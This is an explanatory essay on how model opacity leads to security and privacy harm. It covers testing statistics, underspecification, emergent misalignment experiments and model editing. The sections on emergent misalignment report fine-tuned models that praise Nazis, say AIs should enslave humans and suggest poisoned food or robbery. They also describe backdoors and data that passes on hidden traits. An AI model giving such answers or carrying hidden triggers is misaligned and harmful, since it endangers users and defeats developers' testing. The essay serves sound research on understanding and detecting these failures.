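# Model Opacity as a Source of Security and Privacy Harm

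## What is meant by an opaque model, a hazard and a cascade?

A machine-learning model is opaque when people cannot tell, from what they can inspect, why it produces its outputs. Most models behind today's chatbots and image classifiers are opaque both to the public and to the engineers who train them. Some researchers and standards bodies hold that opacity is dangerous in itself, because people who cannot see why a model behaves as it does will struggle to predict and repair it, and breaches of security and privacy will follow.

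Suppose a customer asks a company's support chatbot about a late delivery, and the chatbot replies with another customer's name, address and order history. The company's engineers can rerun the conversation, but the record may or may not appear again. They cannot identify what in the model produced it or say whether a differently worded question will bring out another record. The record may have come from the model itself, if the developer trained it on old support tickets. It may have come from a customer database that the chatbot can search. Or ordinary software around the model may have mixed up two customers' sessions, in which case the model's opacity had nothing to do with the leak.

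### Why learned weights do not read like program code

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A line of code in the company's order system might compare the logged-in user's account number with the one on the record and refuse access if they differ. An engineer who investigates a leak can find that line, notice that it misses a case, and change it.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic and contains no such line. The input text becomes a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. A unit in the network multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Its output is something like max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Many such units form a layer, each layer feeds the next, and the last one yields a probability for every possible next piece of text. During training, an algorithm compares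 these probabilities with the text that came next and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples, and nobody picks the value of any weight.

With one unit and three inputs, the weights are still easy to interpret. A weight of 2 means that raising its input by one raises the sum by two. With billions of weights in many layers, each weight's effect on the answer depends on a great many others. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts such models with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer added that feature. AI developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training method, and the mechanisms inside the model emerge from these choices without anyone designing them.

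Interpretability research, which tries to make a model's internal workings understandable, gives some idea of how far models are from being understood. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's researchers found a few units in language models that matched a recognisable word or concept, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture. This mixing lets a network represent more concepts than it has units. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of units that correspond to cleaner concepts. They found over 30 million of these concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more.

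The usual term, "black box", is therefore a little misleading. An engineer with white-box access can see the weights and the internal activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an answer). She has every number that bears on the output, but lacks an explanation of those numbers that a person could follow and act on.

### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'*, which much of the later literature starts from, distinguishes three reasons a model may be opaque. A company may keep it secret, to protect its business or to stop people from gaming it. The person examining it may lack the expertise to understand code and statistics. Or the model itself may be hard to understand, because its large-scale arithmetic does not match the way people reason. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure ends secrecy, and hiring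 an expert can make up for a lack of expertise, but neither helps much when even the expert cannot follow the model.

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes that last situation, in which even a system's creators, with the source code, trained parameters and datasets, find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a decision. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that if a developer retrains a model every few weeks, a new version may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. They also call virtually all systems trained on large datasets opaque in principle as well as in practice, but they use "in principle" loosely, to include opacity that remains only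 because nobody has yet worked out the necessary mathematics, which later research might supply. Amodei, for example, bet in 2025 that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years.

In *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), the philosopher Vincent Müller classifies opacity by who does not know how a system reached its output. In shallow opacity, the people affected do not know, but the institution that runs the system could find out. The usual example is a bank that tells an applicant only that "the system has decided". In standard opacity, or black-box opacity, the analysts do not know either. Müller reads Burrell's general definition as describing only shallow opacity. This understates the scope of her paper, because the opacity she locates in the model itself is what he calls standard.

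Müller's deep opacity, which has no counterpart in Burrell, concerns data, although the name suggests an extreme black box. He argues that how much a dataset reveals about a person depends on the methods people will apply to it and the other datasets they will combine it with, including some that do not exist yet. A person's nationality usually reveals little, but if nobody else in the dataset shares it, it may link them to everything else recorded about them. Even a perfect expert therefore cannot justify a promise about what the data will never reveal, and Müller concludes that neither informed consent nor a guarantee of anonymity is secure. Making a model perfectly readable would not solve the problem he describes, which applies to a plain spreadsheet as much as to a neural network. The claim that model opacity leads to harm depends on standard opacity, which is what "opacity" without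 an adjective means from here on.

### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines terms for use in safety standards, describes a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words. Under the Guide's definition, opacity can count as a hazard before anything has gone wrong.

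The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that tracks AI incidents, uses "AI hazard" differently, to mean an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a tester gets the chatbot to reveal a customer's record before launch, the OECD would call that near miss an AI hazard. In the ISO sense, the hazard is the record's presence in the model, which was there before the test and remains afterwards. The ISO sense is better for tracing causes, and the AI Hazard Management list, a catalogue of root causes of AI risk, also uses it.

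Harm needs a wider meaning here than in Guide 51, which covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. A leaked address need involve none of these. A security harm is the damage that results when someone without authority reads or alters data, takes control of a system, or stops its rightful users from using it. A privacy harm is damage to a person from the exposure, inference or use of information about them in ways they had not agreed to and had no reason to expect. Lawyers dispute whether exposure alone is enough or whether it must lead to further damage. The two kinds of harm partly overlap. If a fraudster tricks the chatbot into releasing the record, both occur. If the chatbot gives the record to a stranger who didn't ask for it, there is a privacy harm but no attacker. A company that infers its customers' illnesses from their orders can also cause a privacy harm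 without any breach of its security.

Whether a hazard leads to harm also depends on exposure and vulnerability. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, borrow this scheme from the study of natural disasters. If the hazard is a volcano, exposure is the people and buildings within its reach, and vulnerability is how badly an eruption would harm them, which depends on such things as shelters and evacuation plans. There is a risk only when all three are present. The scheme breaks risk into components and is compatible with defining risk by probability and severity. It explains why a recommender system can matter even though any single bad recommendation does little damage, since every user of a popular platform is exposed.

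For the chatbot, exposure is the number of customers whose records it can reach, and vulnerability is high for a customer who, for example, has moved to get away from a violent partner. The company could reduce exposure by letting the chatbot search only the record of the customer who has logged in. Any leak through the database would then be smaller, even though the model would be just as opaque. This complicates any argument that blames the harm on opacity, because in many cases somebody could have prevented the harm without understanding the model.

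### Unpredictability, unmanageability and the cascade

In this argument, opacity leads to harm through two further hazards. One is unpredictability, the inability to say in advance, with useful confidence, how a model will behave on untested inputs. For the chatbot's operator, useful confidence means knowing whether any reply will contain a stranger's address, without having to foresee the exact sentences.

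Fernández Llorca and colleagues distinguish unpredictability from opacity. They trace unpredictability to training data that covers some kinds of input poorly and to models that fit their training data too closely. They add that it affects "frozen" models, which no longer learn once in use, as well as those that keep changing. The distinction is sound, because a model simple enough to read can have both faults. Zanotti and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a cause outside the model, since people use general-purpose systems in many ways that the designers never anticipated. If a model is also opaque, nobody can compensate for these problems by reading it to see where it will go wrong.

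Unmanageability is the inability to diagnose, correct or stop an unwanted behaviour reliably and without unacceptable losses. The chatbot's leak is unmanageable if the only dependable way to stop it is to switch the chatbot off, leaving thousands of customers without support. It is also unmanageable if the engineers seem to have fixed it but it returns when a customer rephrases the question.

A cascade is a sequence in which one hazard causes another, makes it more likely or worse, or hides it until harm results. In the chatbot example, the alleged cascade would begin when the developer trains the model on support tickets and some of them remain recoverable from its weights, which is called memorisation. Nobody can see this by inspecting the weights, so the operator launches the chatbot without being able to predict which questions will reveal a record. When a customer's question does reveal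 one, the engineers cannot locate its source, and their patch covers only the wording that customer used, so more records leak. Each step is plausible but needs its own evidence, and preventing any one of them, for example by filtering out personal data before training, stops the sequence.

### Who makes the claim

Amodei makes the broadest claim. He calls many of the risks that generative AI poses "ultimately consequences of this opacity", and he thinks people could deal with those risks far more easily if they were able to interpret the models. He applies this to misaligned systems, which take harmful actions their creators did not intend. He argues that developers who do not understand a model's mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict such actions and so struggle to rule them out. His argument does not address privacy, and it comes closest to security when he applies it to misuse. A jailbreak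 is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. A huge number of jailbreaks are possible, and at present the only way to find one is by trial. Amodei suggests that developers might be able to block them all systematically if they could see inside the model.

The other statement comes from Technical Committee 260 (TC260) of China's national standards administration, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's most influential AI standards body. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use, and lists explainability among the inherent risks. According to TC260, the black-box or grey-box inference of deep-learning algorithms results in "unpredictable and untraceable outputs", and anomalies are hard to correct quickly or to trace to their origin for accountability. The committee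 released version 2.0 in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from the European standards expert posted to China, reports that the new version grades AI risks on five levels and organises its safety guidelines by the stages of a system's life.

The TC260 version 1.0 entry on explainability covers the first half of the chain, from opacity to unpredictability and unmanageability, and stops at accountability. Amodei links opacity to a kind of security failure. Neither extends the chain to privacy, as arguments like Müller's do, and neither offers much proof. The TC260 entry asserts the connection in a couple of sentences. It treats unpredictable outputs as a direct result of the black box, which combines two things that Fernández Llorca and colleagues separate. Amodei is in a good position to know how little developers understand of their models,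 but he also runs a company that invests heavily in interpretability and, as he says openly, hopes to gain a commercial advantage from it. His claim that the risks would be "much easier to address" is a prediction about models that nobody has yet been able to interpret fully, and it has to be tested against experiments and the record of actual failures.

### What opacity can do in a cascade

Opacity might cause a fault, worsen its effects, or hide it. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and much loose argument on the subject comes from confusing them.

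Opacity can cause new faults through what people do in ignorance, though this is the hardest of its effects to understand. A model's weights are the same numbers whether or not anybody can read them, so opacity cannot alter what the model computes. But opacity, as Müller stresses, is a relation between people and a system, so it can affect what people do to the model. Suppose an engineer guesses wrongly why the chatbot leaked, retrains it based on that guess, and thereby weakens the refusals that had protected other customers. If she had been able to read the model, she would have made a different change and the new fault would not exist.

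When opacity makes the effects of a fault worse, the fault itself has another origin. The records are in the chatbot's model because the developer chose to train it on raw support tickets. Because the engineers cannot find and remove them, the chatbot leaks for three weeks instead of an afternoon. Other conditions can also make the effects worse, and it is easy to attribute their contribution to opacity. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. The mistake does no harm if a human reviews the video before acting, but the person may die if the system is in a weapon that engages targets on its own. Opacity matters in both versions because users cannot guard against errors they cannot anticipate, but the difference in outcome comes from the weapon's autonomy.

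The clearest example of a hidden fault is a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Black-box testing, which judges a model only by its outputs for chosen inputs, will miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to include the trigger, and opacity prevents anyone from reading it directly from the weights. A fault can also stay hidden after it has caused harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider people injured by an AI product who must prove in court that it was defective and that the defect caused their injury. Even an expert with the manufacturer's full cooperation, including its documentation, training data and logs, would have serious difficulty establishing this.

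A rough way to tell these roles apart is to imagine that the model had the same weights but its operators also had an account of them that they could follow. If the fault would never have arisen, opacity caused it. If the fault would still have existed but somebody would have found it in time, opacity hid it. If the harm would still have happened but on a smaller scale, opacity made it worse. One case can involve more than one of these roles. Opacity played no part in the harm if nothing would have changed, for example because the company's ordinary software mixed up two sessions or because nobody would have read the account before launch.

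## Why is an opaque model hard to predict?

In an ordinary order system, the same line of code compares account numbers for every customer. If that comparison is right, nobody will see a stranger's record by that route, whatever they type. The chatbot's engineers, however, can only put questions to the model and look at the answers, so they have to predict its future replies from a sample of its past ones. They can use statistics to calculate fairly exactly how much they can learn from such a sample.

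### What a clean test establishes

A single black-box test can prove that a fault exists, for example by getting a stranger's address out of the chatbot. A long run of clean results cannot prove that a fault is absent, but it does limit how common the fault can be.

Suppose the chatbot leaks a record on an unknown fraction p of customers' questions, and a tester draws n questions at random from the same pool. Each question passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants the largest p that still fits with a clean run. By convention she rules out any p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely, so the limit is the p that solves

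(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean tests the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the chatbot handles 10 million questions a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 leaks a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tester can't tell from her result. To lower the limit to one leak a day, she would need 30 million clean tests, which is three days' worth of customer questions. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.03%, a run of 10,000 tests would come out clean less than one time in twenty. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.03%.

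The derivation assumes that the tests are independent, so 10,000 rewordings of the same 50 questions do not count as 10,000 tests. It also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If she catches only a fraction s of them, a question seems to pass with probability 1 − sp, and the limit rises to 3/(sn). She can check a leaked address against the customer list, but vaguer faults, such as deceptive or malicious answers, are harder to recognise, and researchers usually have a second language model grade them. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regraded the same answers with different judge models and cut-off rules, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

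### Where the limit stops holding

The figure 3/n applies only to the pool of questions the tester drew from. If customers later ask different kinds of questions, she has no limit for those.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how sharply a model's behavior can change between similar questions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of recipes. A fifth of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They then asked the model eight everyday questions, 100 times each, and found no misaligned answers. If those 800 answers are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of misaligned answers to such questions. They also wrote a seaside version of each question. The model gave misaligned answers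 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

The same group trained models on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and insecure code, which attackers could exploit. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to format each answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. With the same instruction, the rate for GPT-4.1, a later model, was 31.2%. A tester who knew what was in the training data might think of trying fish or Python, but a company that had bought the model from someone else would have little reason to.

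The tester's limit on p also does not show that a model will withstand attack, because p is the average failure rate over ordinary questions and an attacker needs only one input that works. By the same arithmetic that gave the tester her limit, if the leak rate is 0.03%, even an unskilled attacker who tries 10,000 ordinary questions has a 95% chance of at least one leak. An attacker who learns from near misses will need far fewer attempts, and one who has planted a backdoor needs only its trigger.

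Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* argues that people's intuitions about what a model would do mislead them. People predict one another well because they share a biology and a lot of experience, and they apply the same habits to AI systems that sound human but fail in ways no human would. Predicting these failures therefore depends on testing by developers, who in Rane's view currently have little incentive to do it. Rane wants courts to presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. One way a company could rebut the presumption is to show that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its actual uses. Such testing could reveal failures in ordinary uses that the sample included, but it would not protect against an attacker who looks for unusual inputs.

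### Equal scores, different models

Developers knew about a related problem before chatbots became common. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test data but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers, mostly at Google, trained models several times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. In one example, models that detected eye disease equally well on ordinary retinal photographs differed in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers also found similar gaps in language models and in models that predict illness from patient records.

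An opaque model is hard to predict because it has far more adjustable weights than the data can determine, so many settings fit the data about equally well. One model that reads eye photographs may rely on damage to the blood vessels, and another partly on some quirk of the camera. Both cues work on photographs from that camera, so the test score doesn't distinguish the two models.

Opacity makes this hard to predict. If the engineers could see which cues each model relied on, they could reject the second one before any clinic used it. Since they cannot, they have to think of the possibility that a new camera might cause trouble and then test for it, and they will miss any problem they do not think of.

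### Emergent misalignment

The retinal model's unexpected failure was a loss of accuracy, which a cautious engineer might have feared. In early 2025, researchers found a much stranger failure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they intended, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised the Nazis, said that AIs should enslave humans, and recommended muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was tired of her husband. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers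 called the effect emergent misalignment.

Betley described it to Quanta Magazine as a "totally accidental finding". The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that before publication the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and these researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. Their ratings are somewhat better evidence than Betley's remark, since scientists often say that their results surprised them.

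As a control, the team fine-tuned a model on the same requests with secure answers, and it showed no misalignment. A second control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests to ask for flawed code for teaching purposes. It also showed no misalignment, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. But Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found substantial misalignment once their test questions also mentioned an educational purpose, so the earlier result from the second control was sound only for the questions used to test it.

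*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, reproduced the effect and also got it from bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer and no example to copy. Wang and colleagues have a good explanation for why nobody predicted the effect, which is that people would describe the training task in different words ("insecure code") from the result ("generally evil"). A developer who thinks of a dataset as flawed code will test the model's code rather than its wider behavior.

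Later studies have reported higher rates of misaligned answers after training on bad advice than after training on code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on 168 questions outside those fields. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) put the rate above 40% for OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before that training, more than 95% of its answers were aligned.

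### Which models does it affect?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the largest replication, suggests that it is difficult for a developer to learn from these experiments which models are at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, did the same with secure code, and treated the difference between the two as the effect. They gave the models sentences to finish, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the largest open models, described ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version described tracking the person down with a gun.

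GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with one random seed and not with the other. This is another, more alarming case of underspecification. With the same data, model and settings, whether the model turned malicious depended on an arbitrary choice of random seed.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is consistent with the size pattern. Alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four models it examined, including two open models with 235 and 397 billion weights. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relation to size in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For each of eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, it measured the increase in rate after fine-tuning as a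 share of the largest possible increase, (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate before and r′ the rate after. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible outcome. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The largest model in the second study had 70 billion weights, so the study could not have shown a threshold at 200 billion, and most of its datasets contained something other than insecure code. Its insecure-code models scored zero on average on the original eight questions, much as Schreiber and Goldstein would have expected. But those models had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination, which the eight questions did not detect. Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, and in 68%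 of the pairs the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. They trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may come from the random seed, but a developer who trains a model once faces the same randomness.

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the misalignment but conclude that it is an avoidable product of overtraining, because it arrived late, after the models had learned most of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired at least 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, the developer could have stopped before misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill. Their conclusion may well be right for insecure code. But a developer who wants to stop in time must already be testing for misalignment, and the evidence that the early-stopped model is safe is only that a black-box test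 found no problem. When given adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B, one of the two models that consistently became misaligned, behaved much like the fully trained version.

It is also unclear what these experiments measure. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material. They classified 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological answers. Some of the reported misalignment may therefore be a general decline in good behaviour that any unusual training causes, and it is premature to say that a model has "turned evil". This hardly makes the problem less serious for predicting behaviour, since a company is much more likely to fine-tune a model on odd but harmless text than on sabotage.

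The company also can't rely on inspecting its training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed every sequence that contained a number with sinister associations, such as 666. A person could read every remaining sequence without finding anything wrong, yet training on them could still make a model misaligned.

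Opacity did not cause the misalignment in any of these cases. But if the researchers had been able to read GPT-4o's internal workings, they might have foreseen that training it on insecure code would also strengthen malice, and known what to test for.

### Readable systems that nobody can predict

The fact that nobody can read a model doesn't generally mean that nobody can predict it, though the argument so far has relied on that inference. The reverse inference, from unpredictable to unreadable, doesn't hold in general either.

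The equation xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ) is an example of what mathematicians call a chaotic system. It generates a sequence of numbers from a starting value between 0 and 1, and the rule is simple and fully visible. But if two people start from values that differ by one part in ten million, the gap between their results roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about 25 steps the two sequences are unrelated. Anyone who knows the starting value only approximately cannot forecast the thirtieth number, even with a perfect understanding of the rule.

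An opaque model can still be predictable in the respect that matters. Most people cannot predict a strong chess program's next move, and could not follow its calculations if they saw them, but they can be very confident that it will beat them. The system around a model can also make it predictable. If a support chatbot can search only the logged-in customer's record, and nobody trained it on other customers' data, its operator knows that it will not reveal another customer's address, even if no one understands its weights.

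Nobody can forecast the chaotic equation's thirtieth value, but a little algebra proves that this value and every later one will lie between 0 and 1 for any starting point in that range. Understanding a system can thus provide a guarantee about all inputs even when it doesn't provide a forecast. The chatbot's operator wants this kind of guarantee, which no finite number of tests can provide. Opacity matters to prediction mainly because it removes such guarantees, and it matters much less to someone who only needs to forecast typical behaviour.

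### Predicting without understanding

Researchers have tried several ways to make such forecasts without explaining how the model works. One is to predict a model's success from the demands of the task. Researchers rate each task on a set of scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires, and use past results to estimate how demanding a task the model can handle on each scale. In the simplest version, with one scale, the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d))), where d is the demand, θ is the model's ability and a is a constant that sets how steeply the probability falls as demand rises. If ability equals demand, the probability is one half. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied a richer version to large language models in 2025 and could often predict which individual questions a model would get right, including questions from tests they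 had not used to fit the method.

This is a real achievement, and it may be all the prediction someone needs to decide whether a model can do a job. But it covers only the model's abilities, and a leak or a malicious answer depends on how the model behaves. In Domingues and colleagues' fine-tuning results, Llama-3.3-70B lost only 1.7 percentage points on standard tests of ability while its misalignment score rose to 0.306, and Qwen3-8B gained a point while its misalignment score rose to 0.236. A forecast of their abilities made before the fine-tuning would have been about right, but it would have given no warning of the misalignment.

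Other researchers have tried to predict the misbehaviour itself. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran 822 prompts that people had given chatbots through a model before fine-tuning it. They measured how far the model's activations for each prompt lay from the average activation for the fine-tuning data, then graded the model's answers after fine-tuning. The closer a prompt had been to the training data, the more malicious the answers tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering and 0 is no relation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

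These results seriously weaken any claim that emergent misalignment is unforeseeable in principle. They also show that white-box access can help people who have not interpreted what they see, since the distance between activations doesn't explain what the activations mean. However, the figure of −0.73 slightly overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which smooths out unexpected scores on individual prompts. They also reported the result for each model's best-performing layer, although the pattern held at many other layers.

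The method was much worse at predicting the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a random scrap of text to the end of a question could shift the average maliciousness of the answers, with a typical spread of 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, and distance from the training data had almost no relation to these shifts. A second measure did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for the random scraps and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. But the researchers had fitted that measure to the graded answers of the fine-tuned model, so a developer could use it only after training the model and catching it misbehaving. An operator can learn from this work roughly which topics are dangerous, but not yet whether a particular customer's phrasing will trigger malicious answers. A company that rents its model over the internet cannot use the method if it has no access to the activations.

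### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers have offered a more general defence of relying on systems that nobody understands. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. People trust their eyesight on this basis. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to computer simulations as "computational reliabilism", and Durán and others have since applied it to medical AI. On this view, a doctor may trust an opaque model's diagnosis if there is good reason to think the model is reliable. Ways to establish this include checking the software against known results, testing whether small changes in the set-up alter the outcome, consulting experts, and reviewing past successes and failures.

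The position is attractive because it holds AI to no higher standard than aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. It also counters the claim that using an opaque system is inherently irresponsible. Wood and Rebera use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that people with good practical judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they have some basic knowledge of how the systems function.

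But a record of reliability applies only to a particular process under particular conditions. GPT-4o had been in public use for months, but fine-tuning it on 6,000 coding examples made that record a poor guide to the new model's behavior. Dubiński's recipe model would have seemed reliable to any user who never brought up the sea. A reliabilist can correctly reply that a changed model is a new process whose reliability must be established again, but this is a heavy burden for companies that update their models every few weeks.

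The other difficulty is that "usually" is a weak standard when failures are rare but serious. If a chatbot leaks personal data on 0.03% of questions and answers the other 99.97% properly, a customer who asks about a delivery is justified in believing the reply. But that doesn't help the person whose address the chatbot gives to someone else.

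## Why is an opaque model hard to correct?

If a company's chatbot gives a customer's address to a stranger, the customer will want the company to prevent it from happening again. Engineers usually repair software in five steps. They notice the fault, find its cause, change the program, test that the change works, and check that it has not broken anything else.

Suppose the leak comes from the order system, which skips the account-number check when a customer has logged in on two devices. After a complaint, the engineers reproduce the leak, follow the program line by line to where the check is missing, and add the check. They rerun the case that failed, and they can show from the code that every request now passes through the check. Side effects are often the hardest part because other code may depend on the old behaviour, but the engineers can search for every place that uses the code they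 changed.

If the record is in the model's weights, the complaint looks the same, but the engineers may not be able to reproduce the leak, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. They may suspect the old support tickets, but training has spread the tickets' influence over billions of weights that also help produce every other answer. They can retrain the model on further examples, filter its replies, go back to an earlier version, or add a warning to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. They can test any of these changes only by sampling more replies, which cannot rule out a rarer leak, and they cannot list what the change might have broken.

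The contrast between conventional software and neural networks is less stark in practice. Engineers often restart a server or reinstall last week's version without knowing what went wrong, and a large old program can be very hard to follow. But if these quick fixes fail, engineers can still find the cause in conventional software, which they usually can't do in a neural network.

### Editing a stored fact

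Researchers working on model editing try to find where a model stores a fact and change it there. Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential early method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

The researchers used causal tracing to locate the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a prompt that asks which city the Space Needle is in. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 when the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". They then rerun the noisy prompt many times, each time restoring the original activations in one small part of the network. Where this makes "Seattle" likely again, they infer that those activations carry the fact. On average, the effect was strongest in the early layers, so ROME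 edits the model there.

The edit itself treats a layer's weight matrix W as a kind of lookup table. An activation k that represents the subject goes in as a key, and the product Wk comes out as a value, which carries what the model associates with that subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the example of changing the country of which Emmanuel Macron is president from France to England. ROME first searches for a value v\* that would make the model answer "England". It then adds a matrix Δ to W, so that Macron's key k\* produces v\*:

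Δ = (v\* − Wk\*) r / (r·k\*), which gives (W + Δ)k\* = v\*.

Here r is a row of numbers that ROME calculates from k\* and statistics on the keys of many other subjects. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to r·k. If that product is close to zero, the model's other knowledge should stay as it was.

ROME works well on the question it targets. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, edits at the default layer achieved on average 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. Hase and colleagues then tested whether this success was related to causal tracing. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit worked there. The correlation was −0.13 at the default layer and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results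 raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, edits in the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally change worked even though tracing pointed to other layers.

Since ROME succeeded at nearly every layer, there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, tracing results did become related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better. They conclude that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not always show how to change its behaviour. This counts against Amodei's expectation that faults would be much easier to address in interpretable models. It doesn't refute him, because knowing which layer carries a fact is far from understanding how the model uses it.

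### What editing breaks, and what undoes it

A successful edit may also change less than it seems to. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so an engineer must edit both.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found a more basic failure. In one example, an editor changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then completes both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods they tested failed on such negations, on all four datasets, and the edited models did much worse when asked whether the new fact was true or false. Liu and colleagues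 suspect that the edit merely links the name to the word "English". An engineer who checked the edit only with the original question and a few paraphrases would have approved it.

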